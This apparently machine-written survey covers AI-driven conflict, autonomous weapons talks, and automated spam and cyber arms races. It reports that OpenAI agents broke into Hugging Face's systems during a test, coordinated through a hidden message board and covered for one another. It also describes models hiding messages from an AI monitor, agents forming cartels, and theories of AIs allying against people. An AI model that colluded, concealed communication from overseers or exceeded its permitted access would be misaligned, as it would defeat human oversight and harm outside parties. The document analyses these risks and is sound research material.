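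After a collision or a mistaken shot, a government would still need to persuade the other side that it had been an accident. This is difficult partly because a deliberate attacker could make the same claim. The side responsible for a real accident may also try to take advantage of it, as the models sometimes did in Payne's game, reasoning that the opponent would now think them more reckless than they were. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games.

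Altmann and Sauer suggest recording devices to check compliance with a ban on autonomous weapons, and these could also help settle such claims. Each weapon would keep a secure log of what its sensors detected and what its operators ordered, and a government under suspicion would give the log to an international body. The log might be useful after an incident, but it would probably arrive too late for leaders who had minutes to decide.

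### The UN talks

Altmann and Sauer wanted a binding ban on weapons that make life-and-death decisions without people. They thought a narrower deal to keep swarms apart was unlikely, because militaries would have to give up too much capability. States have instead debated autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified and that already bans blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so any country can block an agreement.

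The convention's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons has done some preparatory work. Its draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), includes a provisional definition of a weapon system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. A United Nations transcript records that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, then proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, the convention's members instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The agreed text allows work on an instrument to begin but does not settle whether the instrument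 will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Even a binding accord might do little about flash wars, because the draft definition describes one side's weapon, while a flash war comes from how two sides' weapons react to each other. Requiring a person to approve each attack would slow the exchange enough for people to step in, but a person who only has to supervise could still be too slow. An incidents agreement would be easier to start, since it does not need the consent of 128 countries. The United States and the Soviet Union signed theirs between themselves in 1972.

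## Theories of conflict among advanced AIs, 2019 to 2026

Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so two rational opponents should prefer to agree beforehand on roughly the outcome a fight would produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked what stops states from doing this. Since about 2019, researchers have applied his answers to advanced AI systems that might bargain or fight on behalf of companies, governments or themselves. They disagree about whether AIs are more dangerous to people outside a dispute when they fight or when they reach agreements.

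### The bargaining model

Suppose agents A and B both want a prize worth 100, such as a block of computing capacity. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking all of it and loses 10 either way. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each of them. Both would do better by agreeing to any split that gives A between 40 and 60 and B the rest.

In general, if the prize is worth V, A wins with probability p, and the two sides lose a and b by fighting, then A will accept any share above pV − a, and B will let A have any share below pV + b. These limits are a + b apart, which is 20 here. If A's chance of winning were 90%, A's share would have to lie between 80 and 100, but the gap would still be 20, so relative strength affects the terms of a deal without determining whether one exists. The result assumes that the prize can be divided and that neither side likes gambling for its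 own sake.

Now suppose the fight would also disable a network that other people rely on, costing them 200. The range of acceptable deals stays the same, because neither agent pays any of this. If a rule charged each agent half, fighting would be worth 40 − 100 = −60 to each, and both would rather walk away with nothing than fight. Even if the loser had no money left and only the winner paid its 100, fighting would be worth −10 to each agent.

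Fearon noted that leaders may start wars because they enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. He thought this was very important in practice, but deliberately set it aside because he wanted to explain why a side would fight even when it bears the costs itself.

### Why a deal can fail

One reason for conflict is private information. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 points, and a fight would give the winner all 100 but take 10 from each side. A makes B a take-it-or-leave-it offer without knowing how strong B is. B is equally likely to be weak, with a 40% chance of winning a fight, or strong, with an 80% chance. A weak B will accept 30, but a strong B will accept no less than 70. If A offers 70, there is no fight and A keeps 30. If A offers 30, it keeps 70 when B is weak, but when B is strong they fight, which is worth only 10 to A on average. The low offer therefore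 gives A an average of 40, so it is better for A even though it leads to a fight half the time.

B can't solve this by announcing that it is strong, because a weak B would say the same. B may also be unable to prove its strength. If its advantage is knowing about a secret flaw in A's software, revealing the flaw lets A repair it.

Agents can also end up fighting because they can't make binding promises. Suppose A and B have even odds today, but an upgrade will soon raise A's chance of winning to 90%. Fighting will then be worth 80 to A, so B can't expect to keep more than 20. A would promise to honour an even split after the upgrade, but nothing would force it to do so. Fighting now is worth 40 to B, so B attacks. Hammond and colleagues mention a theory that Germany's fear of a rising Russia contributed in this way to the First World War.

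Finally, some prizes can't be divided. Fearon doubted that this explains many wars, because opponents can usually add money or other issues to a deal, or draw lots. Mafia bosses apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. A fair draw for the prize of 100 is worth 50 to each agent, more than the 40 from fighting. But whoever loses the draw has nothing, while fighting is still worth 40, so the draw works only if the loser can't back out. The political scientist Powell (2006) therefore treats indivisible prizes as a commitment problem.

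Charging each agent 100 for the harm to bystanders would prevent the fight in all three examples, because even the worst peaceful outcome would then be better for each agent than fighting. But this requires someone who can collect the money. A court could collect it from two companies, but nobody could collect it from rival armies.

### Why aligned AIs might still fight

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, works to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale and considers conflict one of the most important and neglected possible causes of such suffering. Jesse Clifton wrote the group's research agenda on conflict, drawing on Fearon's explanations.

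Its central point is that alignment does not remove any of the obstacles to a deal. An AI that faithfully serves its owner will also bluff for its owner and distrust a rival's promises. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* examines two ways damaging conflicts could occur between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AIs with broadly human abilities. Very capable AIs might fail to avoid a fight that neither wanted. Or a fight might harm people a great deal and the AIs little or not at all, so the AIs would have no reason to avoid it. The bystanders' loss of 200 in the example is a harm of this second kind.

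Hammond and colleagues, who include Clifton, similarly argue that more intelligence may not solve the problem of private information, because it comes from the agents' incentives rather than a lack of ability. They compare advanced AIs to adults, who can stop children from fighting but still fight among themselves.

AIs may have bargaining tools that people lack. In theory, a program can let a rival read its code to predict what it will do. It could also reveal a secret only if the rival will not use it to impose a worse deal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an AI might rewrite its own goals so that others can trust its promises. An AI that truly wanted to honour an even split would not go back on it after an upgrade.

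But the same ability makes threats more believable. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash. Hammond and colleagues warn that AIs could similarly race to make commitments first. Their example is Perimeter, a Soviet system built to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if the country's leaders were dead.

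Aligning an AI with human values can also endanger people by inviting threats against them. The Center on Long-Term Risk is especially worried about threats against altruistic values. If an AI cares about people, a rival can pressure it by threatening to hurt them. Clifton's agenda discusses a possible defence called a surrogate goal. The AI's designers would make it care just as much about preventing something harmless, so that a rival could threaten to do that instead. For this to work, the rival would have to believe that the AI cared about the harmless thing, and would need a reason to choose the harmless threat.

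These arguments show that aligned AIs could fight, but they don't show that such fights would be common. If courts enforce contracts between two companies, the companies' AIs can rely on each company to keep its promises, and only the problem of private information remains. There is more reason to worry about states and about anonymous agents that nobody can sue.

### Harm with no single AI at fault

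Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, describes a slower disaster in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In this story, companies adopt software that manages their staff better than human managers do, and companies that refuse it fall behind. Highly automated firms in construction, materials and utilities come to trade mostly with one another. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to use consumer protection laws against them. Eventually they deplete or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

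Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and then with banks that automate to avoid being left behind. The ending stays the same each time, so Critch argues that competitive pressure drives the outcome and that fixing or shutting down one company's AI may not prevent it. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up.

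Critics objected that the story assumes, without saying so, that the AIs are misaligned. They argued that shareholders also need air and water, so an AI that served them well would warn them and look for a way to avoid the disaster. Critch replied that a board might tell its automated chief executive to stop consulting it, because the meetings slow the company down. Every board might want all the companies to slow down, but none wants to do it alone. On this account, the disaster happens because the companies fail to negotiate a joint slowdown. Competition law could make such an agreement harder to reach.

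Critch and his critics also disagreed about how much it would cost a company to protect people. Suppose two firms each produce as much in a year as they own, and one reinvests everything while the other sets aside 1% of its output for human needs. After ten years, the second firm is only about 5% smaller. If it sets aside 20%, it is about 65% smaller. The critics expect the cost to be tiny in the long run. Critch accepts that but thinks the disadvantage could be decisive early on, when firms are competing for a lead.

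A modest rule that applies to every firm could solve much of the problem if the critics are right about the cost. If Critch is right, the rule matters even more, but companies and countries have a stronger reason to avoid it. In one version of the story, some countries loosen their rules to attract the automated firms, and stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. Critch recommends reducing the pressure to compete and giving AIs strong preferences against pushing people aside.

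### Fear of agreement between AIs

Other researchers expect very capable AIs to overcome the obstacles to a deal and worry about what the AIs would agree to. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. In the example, a deal between A and B spares bystanders the loss of 200. But the model also allows A and B to agree to take 200 from bystanders and share it.

*A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* describes how AIs with different goals could form an alliance against people without ever discussing it. Each AI would join and share the gains honestly if it could make a binding deal, but human supervisors prevent such deals. Each knows that the others are clever enough to reason exactly as it does, so it expects that if it chooses to join and share fairly, the others will too.

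This requires AIs that think very much alike. It also depends on the disputed idea that a rational agent may treat its own decision as settling what similar agents do. An AI that took the others' decisions as already fixed would do better to let them take the risk and then keep more than its share.

AIs might also build a joint successor, give it a weighted mixture of their goals, and hand their resources over to it. After that, they would no longer need to trust each other. To agree on the weights, though, they would probably have to inspect each other's goals, and nobody knows whether even a very advanced AI could separate its goals from the rest of its neural network.

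Supporters of this view also compare people to a pre-industrial tribe visited by two industrial nations. A reply to *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* points out that colonial powers fought one another constantly and that local peoples often took sides. This history undermines the prediction that the AIs would ally, but is not very reassuring, because many of those peoples lost their land whichever power won.

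A better objection is that an AI could make a deal with people instead. AIs can talk to people as easily as to each other, and people have courts and contracts that could make their promises more believable. But people may be unwilling to offer AIs a large share of future resources, and a few individuals can't guarantee that later governments will respect an AI's rights.

### Rivalry as protection

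Supporters of checks and balances prefer several AIs, each strong enough to restrain the others, to a single dominant one. *Welcome New Players*, a book chapter from the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, argues that even the prospect of one AI taking over is dangerous, because groups that feel threatened will try to stop it and may strike first. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses Fearon's theory to give a similar warning about pre-emptive war, the same danger as in the upgrade example but with far more at stake.

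The engineer Eric Drexler is another prominent supporter. Hammond and colleagues report that Drexler considers it straightforward to prevent AIs from colluding by restricting how they communicate and controlling their designs, training data and objectives. Developers already use some AIs to check the work of others, and network defenders use AI against automated attacks. Hammond and colleagues caution that these safety checks fail if the AIs collude, and that hardly anyone has tested how robust the checks are.

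In one experiment, a language model tried to hide a message in ordinary-looking text so that another model could read it but an AI monitor would not notice. GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time and the stronger GPT-4 26%. The researchers had told the models to hide the messages, so the result shows ability, not willingness. These models are old, but the monitor was as capable as the models it monitored, which suggests that better monitors alone may not fix the problem.

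Some who fear collusion add that an AI built to catch another's lies has to be good at thinking about deception, which could make it more dangerous. The AIs must also be opposed enough to report one another but not so opposed that they fight. If one AI suddenly pulls ahead, its rivals have the same reason to attack as agent B had before the upgrade.

### People as a party to the bargain

The arguments so far mostly treat people as owners, customers or victims. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein asks what happens if people and AIs bargain directly, and he thinks war between them is relatively likely. AI abilities are hard to measure, so both sides may overestimate their chances of winning. These abilities can also grow quickly, which makes any settlement hard to trust.

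Goldstein also worries that such a war would be harder to limit. Opponents often limit their wars by sparing things that both sides have, such as cities and civilians. An AI may have neither, so it couldn't offer to spare its opponent's civilians in return for the safety of its own. The same reasoning applies to a fight between two AIs, since neither would have civilians of its own.

The bargaining model applies only while each side can seriously harm the other. Goldstein notes that it does not apply when people step on anthills. If AIs became that much stronger than people, they could ignore human losses just as A and B ignored the 200. Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities more carefully, limiting their growth and giving AIs a role in democratic institutions. Limiting growth would itself require rival developers and governments to trust one another's promises.

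### Assumptions and evidence

| View | Commitment | Transparency | Parties | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned AIs can still fight | Promises are often unreliable, and threats may be believable | Limited, so bluffing can pay | AIs and their owners | As AIs improve, they settle serious disputes without fights or threats, even when they have secrets |
| Competition can ruin living conditions | Firms can't agree to slow down together | Regulators can't follow what firms do | Firms, with the public only as customers | Firms that bear real costs to protect people keep up with rivals that don't |
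| AIs will ally against people | AIs can bind themselves or predict each other's choices | High between AIs, low for people | Mainly AIs | Very capable AIs with different goals fight or report each other when an alliance would pay |
| Rivalry protects people | AIs can't make secret deals last | People can check one AI's report against another's | Several AIs, and people able to reward or punish them | AIs from different developers cover for each other |

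*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a group of OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test of their hacking skills. The agents shared attack methods on a hidden message board made of file names. One agent reasoned that it should continue partly because its peers were doing the same. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set it up again. No evidence has emerged that any of the agents tried to stop or report the others.

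The incident is a reason not to assume that AIs will police one another by default. It is weaker evidence about alliances between AIs with different goals, because these agents came from one company and were trying to pass the same kind of test. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these tests. Anderson recommends always using a different model as the monitor, ideally one from a different family, but the incident does not show whether such a monitor would have raised the alarm.

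Experiments have produced both conflict and collusion among AI agents. When Anthropic gave its agents conflicting goals, they sabotaged one another, which is consistent with the view that aligned AIs can still fight. In a simulated market, its models formed illegal cartels. According to Anderson, the cartels and other bad behaviour in that market disappeared after Anthropic removed some of the training it blamed for them. This suggests that training, and not only capability, affects whether agents fight or collude.

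Those who fear an alliance of AIs against people are mostly thinking of far more capable systems, so fights between today's agents do not refute that fear. A better test would be to follow agents with different goals through successive generations of models. If later generations settled more of their disputes, the next step would be to measure how much those settlements harmed everyone else.

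## Automated content against automated filters, 2016 to 2026

A spammer and a spam filter's operator have almost nothing to bargain over, because every post that gets past the filter is a gain for one and a loss for the other. Their conflict harms other people when the filter wrongly blocks posts, papers or accounts that look like a bot's, an error called a false positive.

A spammer sends out many versions of a message and checks which ones get through. The platform's engineers train the filter on those, or set it to block posts on weaker suspicion. The spammer then makes the next batch look more like ordinary writing, so the filter has fewer signs of spam to detect. As the filter tightens, it blocks more legitimate posts, or the platform makes more people prove that they are human. With language models, spammers can produce a thousand different versions of a message almost as easily as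 one.

### What a small error rate does

Suppose a platform receives a million posts, of which 1% are spam. A filter with a 1% false-positive rate blocks 9,900 of the 990,000 legitimate posts. If it also catches 90% of the 10,000 spam posts, more than half of the posts it blocks are legitimate. If the platform then tightens the filter to catch 99% of the spam, and the false-positive rate rises to 3%, the filter blocks 900 more spam posts and 19,800 more legitimate ones, or 22 legitimate posts for each additional spam post.

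Platforms tend to publish a different figure, precision, which is the share of removals that were correct. Precision can improve without helping honest users. If the spam in the example grew to 990,000 posts, the first filter's precision would rise from 48% to 99%, but it would still block the same 9,900 legitimate posts.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision, the share of removals that were correct, at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta estimated that it wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts. But users produced hundreds of billions of posts that quarter, so even a rate of one in 10,000 would mean tens of millions of wrongful removals. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) shows precision of about 91% and 92%, respectively, by mid-2026. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people at the company produce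 these estimates by re-examining a sample of removed posts, so the estimates depend on Meta's own reading of its rules.

Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) acknowledges that an attack on the platform can temporarily increase wrongful removals of outsiders' posts, because Meta then removes more posts overall. Ordinary faults have the same effect, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a bug that briefly more than doubled false positives in late 2025.

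### Why a filter that is harder to game costs honest people more

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes the contest as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a filter. Contestant sees it and can change what it submits, but does so only if being accepted is worth more than the money or effort the change takes. Jury wants to judge Contestant as it was before any change.

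The paper's example is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their homes. That number predicts success well until parents fill their attics with unread books. Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, a book costs $1, and a family will spend up to $50 to get in. If the school requires 100 books, every family with 50 or more can get in. If it requires 150, a family with 99 books would have to spend $51 and gives up, while a family with 100 spends $50 and gets in. The school now admits the children it wanted, but every family that started with 100 to 149 books has to buy more that nobody will read.

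When costs have this simple structure, Hardt and colleagues showed how to find a nearly ideal filter efficiently. They tested the method on review spam from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard filter even when there was little gaming and they had only a rough idea of the spammers' costs. For more complicated costs, they proved that finding a nearly ideal filter is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extended this intractability result to the easier task of finding a filter that no small change would improve.

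*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) considers the families who have to buy the books. It defines a filter's social burden as the average cost to a deserving person of passing it. It proves that any filter more accurate under gaming than one designed without gaming in mind also imposes a higher burden. In the paper's model, every filter amounts to a minimum score. The only way to improve accuracy once people adapt is to raise that minimum, which never lowers the cost of passing for anyone.

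The burden is also uneven. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Raising the minimum score to guard against gaming therefore burdened creditworthy Black borrowers more, and the gap widened as the minimum rose. Milli and colleagues show that the same happens to any group that finds each step towards passing harder.

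That result matters when only the cheats have automated. Suppose they can get books for 50 cents each while honest families still pay $1. A cheat with 50 books can reach 150 by spending $50, so the school has to require 200 to keep out everyone who started with fewer than 100. An honest family with 100 to 149 books can't reach 200 for $50, so it is shut out rather than having to pay to get in.

*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) presents a training method that lets designers choose how much accuracy to give up for a lower burden. The proof assumes that the available evidence is fixed. A new kind of evidence that is easy for honest people to provide and hard for spammers to provide could make a filter both more accurate and less burdensome.

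Many institutions keep their filters secret to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues consider this unreliable, because details leak and outsiders can work out much of the rest from the filter's decisions. Secrecy also hurts people the filter wrongly blocks, since they can't tell what to fix or dispute.

### Wikipedia's bots

Bots can repeatedly reverse each other's work without being in a contest. *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016), by Tsvetkova and colleagues, tracked how often Wikipedia's editing bots undid one another's changes between 2001 and 2010. Such reversals were common, and some disputes lasted for years, even though all the bots were meant to help the encyclopedia.

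Geiger and Halfaker, who had studied Wikipedia's bots for years, were surprised by this. In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018), they repeated the analysis and looked at what the edits were for. Most of the reversals were routine maintenance, and some were closer to collaboration. For instance, a bot called Addbot deleted links that other bots had added between language editions, because Wikipedia had started storing those links in a central database.

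Geiger and Halfaker have the stronger case, since counting reversals is not enough to tell a dispute from an update. They accept that some bots conflict. But Wikipedia has a group of editors who approve bots, and researchers who had studied how it governs them for almost a decade had not mentioned fighting on such a scale. Platforms that fight spam have to guess which accounts are bots, because spammers do not apply for approval.

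### Banned accounts

Wrongly removing an account does more damage than wrongly removing a post. In March 2026, Meta introduced AI tools for customer support and enforcement, promising to catch more scams with fewer mistakes (Meta, 2026). That same month, it flagged Camille Hanson's accounts for deletion. Her English-teaching business had nearly a million followers. Meta accused her of fraud and deception, rejected her appeal a week later and refused to review it again. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) relays a New York Times investigation of this and similar cases.

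Some people lose their accounts to both sides of the contest. Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, and Meta then deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and messaged Meta's staff, but recovered the accounts only after a newspaper intervened. In September a Toronto woman lost a Facebook profile she had kept for 20 years. According to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), Meta closed her appeal within minutes and never told her which rule she had broken.

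Such complaints reached the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, when it took its first case about a banned account. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) upheld the ban because the user had threatened a journalist. The board received more than 750 public comments, many from people who said Meta had banned them over child exploitation content they had never posted. Others said that strangers had taken over their accounts, or that no person had reviewed their appeals. In the journalist's case, Meta had made the opposite mistake, acting on the threats only after she complained to employees she knew.

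In October Meta banned the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement against President Trump, and later apologised. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that bans often hit queer and progressive accounts, which has led critics to accuse Meta of censorship. Without figures on who gets banned, outsiders can't tell whether these groups are banned more often than others.

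The available evidence doesn't show how common wrongful bans are. Meta's precision figures cover posts, not account bans, and complaints come only from people who choose to make them, such as the more than 60,000 who signed a petition for explanations and human review. The number of wrongful bans could be large. Meta took down 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres in 2025, so an error rate of 1% would have meant about 109,000 wrongful bans.

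Meta says its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. It also says older tools were responsible for the five bans the newspaper asked about. If the 13% refers to mistakes per decision, the total number of mistakes would still rise if the new tools made at least 15% more decisions than the people they replaced.

### Writers and readers

Teachers and editors use AI-text detectors to catch machine-written work. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors flagged about 61% of them as AI-written. The detectors rarely made this mistake with essays by American schoolchildren. Such detectors look for predictable wording, which is common among people writing in a second language. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate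 fell to about 12%. Honest writers could therefore lower their risk of being flagged by using ChatGPT, whose output the detectors were meant to catch. Newer detectors may do better, but even a 1% error rate would put the writers of 90 essays under suspicion at a university that checks 9,000 honest ones.

Website defenses against crawlers (programs that download pages in bulk, often to train AI models) can also slow down or block human readers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that bots made up about 35% of its page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. Many free-software projects have since adopted Anubis, a tool that makes each visitor's browser solve a small computing puzzle before the page loads. The puzzle takes longer on an old phone than on a new laptop, and readers who have turned off JavaScript, the language it runs in, can't get in at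 all.

The puzzle may burden readers more than crawlers. If it takes one second of computing to solve, a crawler that solves it a million times needs about 278 hours of processor time, which costs about $14 at five cents an hour.

### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

arXiv is a free online archive where scientists post papers before peer review, and it relies on volunteer moderators. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that it received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The latest batch generated almost 9,000 support tickets. AI tools have weakened the limit that writing time used to place on how many papers one person could submit.

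arXiv had already tightened its rules. The Decoder reported that computer scientists could no longer post review articles and position papers without outside peer review. CERN Courier (2026) describes one-year suspensions for authors whose papers contain clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that do not exist. Then, on 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, which it called a stopgap.

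Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4.4% more than in September. Monthly growth had averaged just under 3% over the previous two years. One month of data is too little to judge the cap, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. But a cap per author can't reduce the total much if most of the growth comes from people who each submit one or two papers.

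The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that large collaborations can also get round the limit by taking turns, because it applies to whoever submits a paper. Three co-authors can submit six papers a month between them, while a researcher working alone can submit two. The biologist Avasthi (2026) objects that rejected papers count towards the limit and that the pace of science now depends on how much time moderators have. Without a limit, though, honest authors might have to wait longer for moderation.

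### What each remedy costs an honest user

Platforms can reduce false positives by blocking less. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) claims that US enforcement mistakes have fallen by more than 75% since the company began trying to reduce them. Meta later reported that most kinds of harmful content were no more common than before. It found more bullying on Facebook, and more nudity and violence on both Facebook and Instagram, but attributed these increases largely to changes in how it labels samples. A looser filter helps users who were wrongly blocked before, but it harms the targets of abuse if those explanations are wrong.

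Appealing to a person takes the user time, and a business may lose income while it waits. Human review is also expensive for the platform. In the million-post example, if everyone whose post was wrongly blocked by the first filter appealed and each review took five minutes, reviewers would need 825 hours. If spammers' software also appealed against every correct removal, the total would rise to 1,575 hours. Automated appeals are cheaper, but they give attackers another system to exploit. In May 2026 hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts, according to Constantin's report.

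InternetUA's *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень* (2026) explains that under EU law, users who lose an appeal to a platform can take the dispute to a certified outside body. They pay a small fee and the platform usually covers the rest, but the decision does not bind the platform. For minor violations, Meta has a quicker alternative, a short course on its rules that clears a first strike. Innocent users who take the course avoid a long dispute, but Meta still treats them as if they needed to learn the rules.

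Rate limits don't affect people who stay below them, which is most people if the limit is generous. They do little to stop a spammer with thousands of accounts unless the platform also checks who is behind each one. Identity checks make extra accounts harder to get, but honest users have to hand over documents, which may exclude people who lack them or need anonymity. A later section covers the further problems with identity systems for AI agents. Provenance checks look for a record of the camera or software that made a file. They reveal less about the person, but someone with older equipment has no record to show.

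A platform can require a small deposit for each post, which the user loses only if the platform judges the post to be spam. Suppose a filter catches 90% of spam and a spam post that gets through earns 9 cents. Each attempt then earns 0.9 cents on average, so a deposit of just over one cent, lost nine times out of ten, makes spamming unprofitable. With a 1% false-positive rate, an honest user would lose an average of about a hundredth of a cent per post. Because honest users nearly always get the deposit back, it is one way to ease the trade-off that Milli and colleagues identified. But the deposit has to grow with the spammer's profit. A scam post that earns $90 calls for a deposit of more than $10, which many honest users could not spare. A platform that keeps the lost deposits also makes money when it wrongly flags honest posts.

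Labelling limits the damage when a filter is wrong. The music service Deezer labels tracks that it identifies as fully AI-generated and keeps them out of its recommendations, but does not remove them. A musician whose song is mislabelled can still send listeners to it, but will find few new ones through Deezer and may have to convince existing fans that a person made the song.

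## Automated attack and defence of computer networks, 2003 to 2026

On 18 August 2003, a worm written to repair other people's computers brought much of the US Navy's unclassified network nearly to a standstill. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. This one, known as Welchia or Nachi, got in through the same Windows flaw that an earlier worm, Blaster, had been using to spread. It removed Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. UC Davis' *Campus Identifies "Nachi" (aka "Welchia") Internet Worm* told users that Welchia would reportedly delete itself on 1 January 2004.

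The damage came from the way Welchia looked for machines to fix. Each copy sent pings, short messages that check whether a computer is at an address, and the copies did not share a list of the addresses they had tried. A thousand copies each checking a whole network of 65,536 addresses would send more than 65 million pings, instead of the 65,536 needed to check it once. Every machine the worm repaired also joined the search. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Increase in ICMP scans* reported a "remarkable increase" in this traffic within a few hours.

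The Navy's network had kept Blaster out, but Welchia almost stopped web access on 50,000 of its PCs, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). Smarter MSP, a trade blog, adds that Air Canada had to check in passengers by hand and that the worm disrupted visa processing at the State Department. In *Urgent*, a warning to university security staff, Pearson (2003) reported that some universities had blocked all pings, which their own technicians use to find faults. Rowe (2003) wrote that the flood of pings "effectively stopped all traffic" at Oakland University in Michigan, where a power cut had already affected the network.

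Microsoft had released the patch a month earlier. The Navy was still testing it, because previous patches had caused problems, and was about to install it when Welchia arrived. A Navy captain said that this caution usually helps but sometimes does harm.

Some security specialists had argued for "defensive worms" that would spread repairs faster than people could. Weaver (2003), a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought the Navy's experience should end the case for them. Welchia's author could not have tested it on all the networks it would enter, and their owners had not agreed to let it in.

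### A contest that charged for downtime

In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking contest that LegitBS's *what is cyber grand challenge* (2016) describes as "Capture The Flag for autonomous computers". Twenty-eight teams took part in the qualifying round, and seven machines reached the final. Over 96 rounds, each machine ran its own copies of 82 small network services, patched them, and looked for flaws to use against the other six. Nobody could help the machines during play, and they lost points if their defences disrupted their own services.

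The people who designed the scoring explain it in Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*. They could not reward security alone, because a service that does nothing is perfectly secure. In each round, every service earned

100 × availability × security × attack.

The availability score ranged from 0 to 1, depending on how many test requests the service answered correctly and how much extra time and memory it used. The security score was 2 if no rival broke into the service that round and 1 if any did. The attack score rose from 1 to 2 as the machine broke into a larger share of its rivals. The test requests stood in for users, so a patch that locked users out scored zero no matter how well it stopped attackers.

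Replacing a service also took it offline for one round. Without the attack bonus, a service left alone earned 200 points a round if it was safe and 100 if a rival was breaking in. A patch therefore lost 200 points at first and gained 100 for each round in which it kept a rival out. With ten rounds left, patching in advance raised the expected score only if the chance of a break-in lasting all ten rounds was above 20%. Competitors proved only 20 of the 82 services vulnerable, and Price and colleagues conclude that machines would have scored higher by waiting to patch until someone attacked.

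In *the only winning move*, the blogger fuzyll (2016) recalculated the scores and found that a machine that did nothing could have come third, ahead of five of the seven finalists. It would have earned 258,500 points, compared with 270,042 for the winner, Mayhem. Mayhem did nothing for about the last 30 rounds because of a delay in receiving data. The calculation may overstate the idle machine's score, since some attacks that failed against patched services might have worked against unpatched ones.

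This result depends on the penalty the organisers set for downtime. If a team had lost a tenth of a round for each replacement instead of a whole round, patching in advance would have been worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in was above 2%. Real organisations face a similar choice, except that much of the harm from downtime falls on their customers.

The contest also produced unintended spillovers. To prevent floods of traffic, its designers had limited each machine to ten attacks per round on each service of each rival. One team got round this limit with attacks that left the rival's computer running an endless loop, which could slow other services on the same computer. The slowdown was hard to trace to its source. At least two teams badly slowed their own services with faulty patches. Another team's machine detected that some services were responding slowly and restored the unpatched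 versions, although the patches were fine and an unrelated service was using up the processor.

DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, moved from small programs written for the competition to open-source software that many companies and governments use. *SoK* (2026), a review of the contest, reports that 42 teams entered and seven reached the 2025 final with systems that find and repair flaws without human help.

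### What attacking models can do

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests language models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended one. AISI reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

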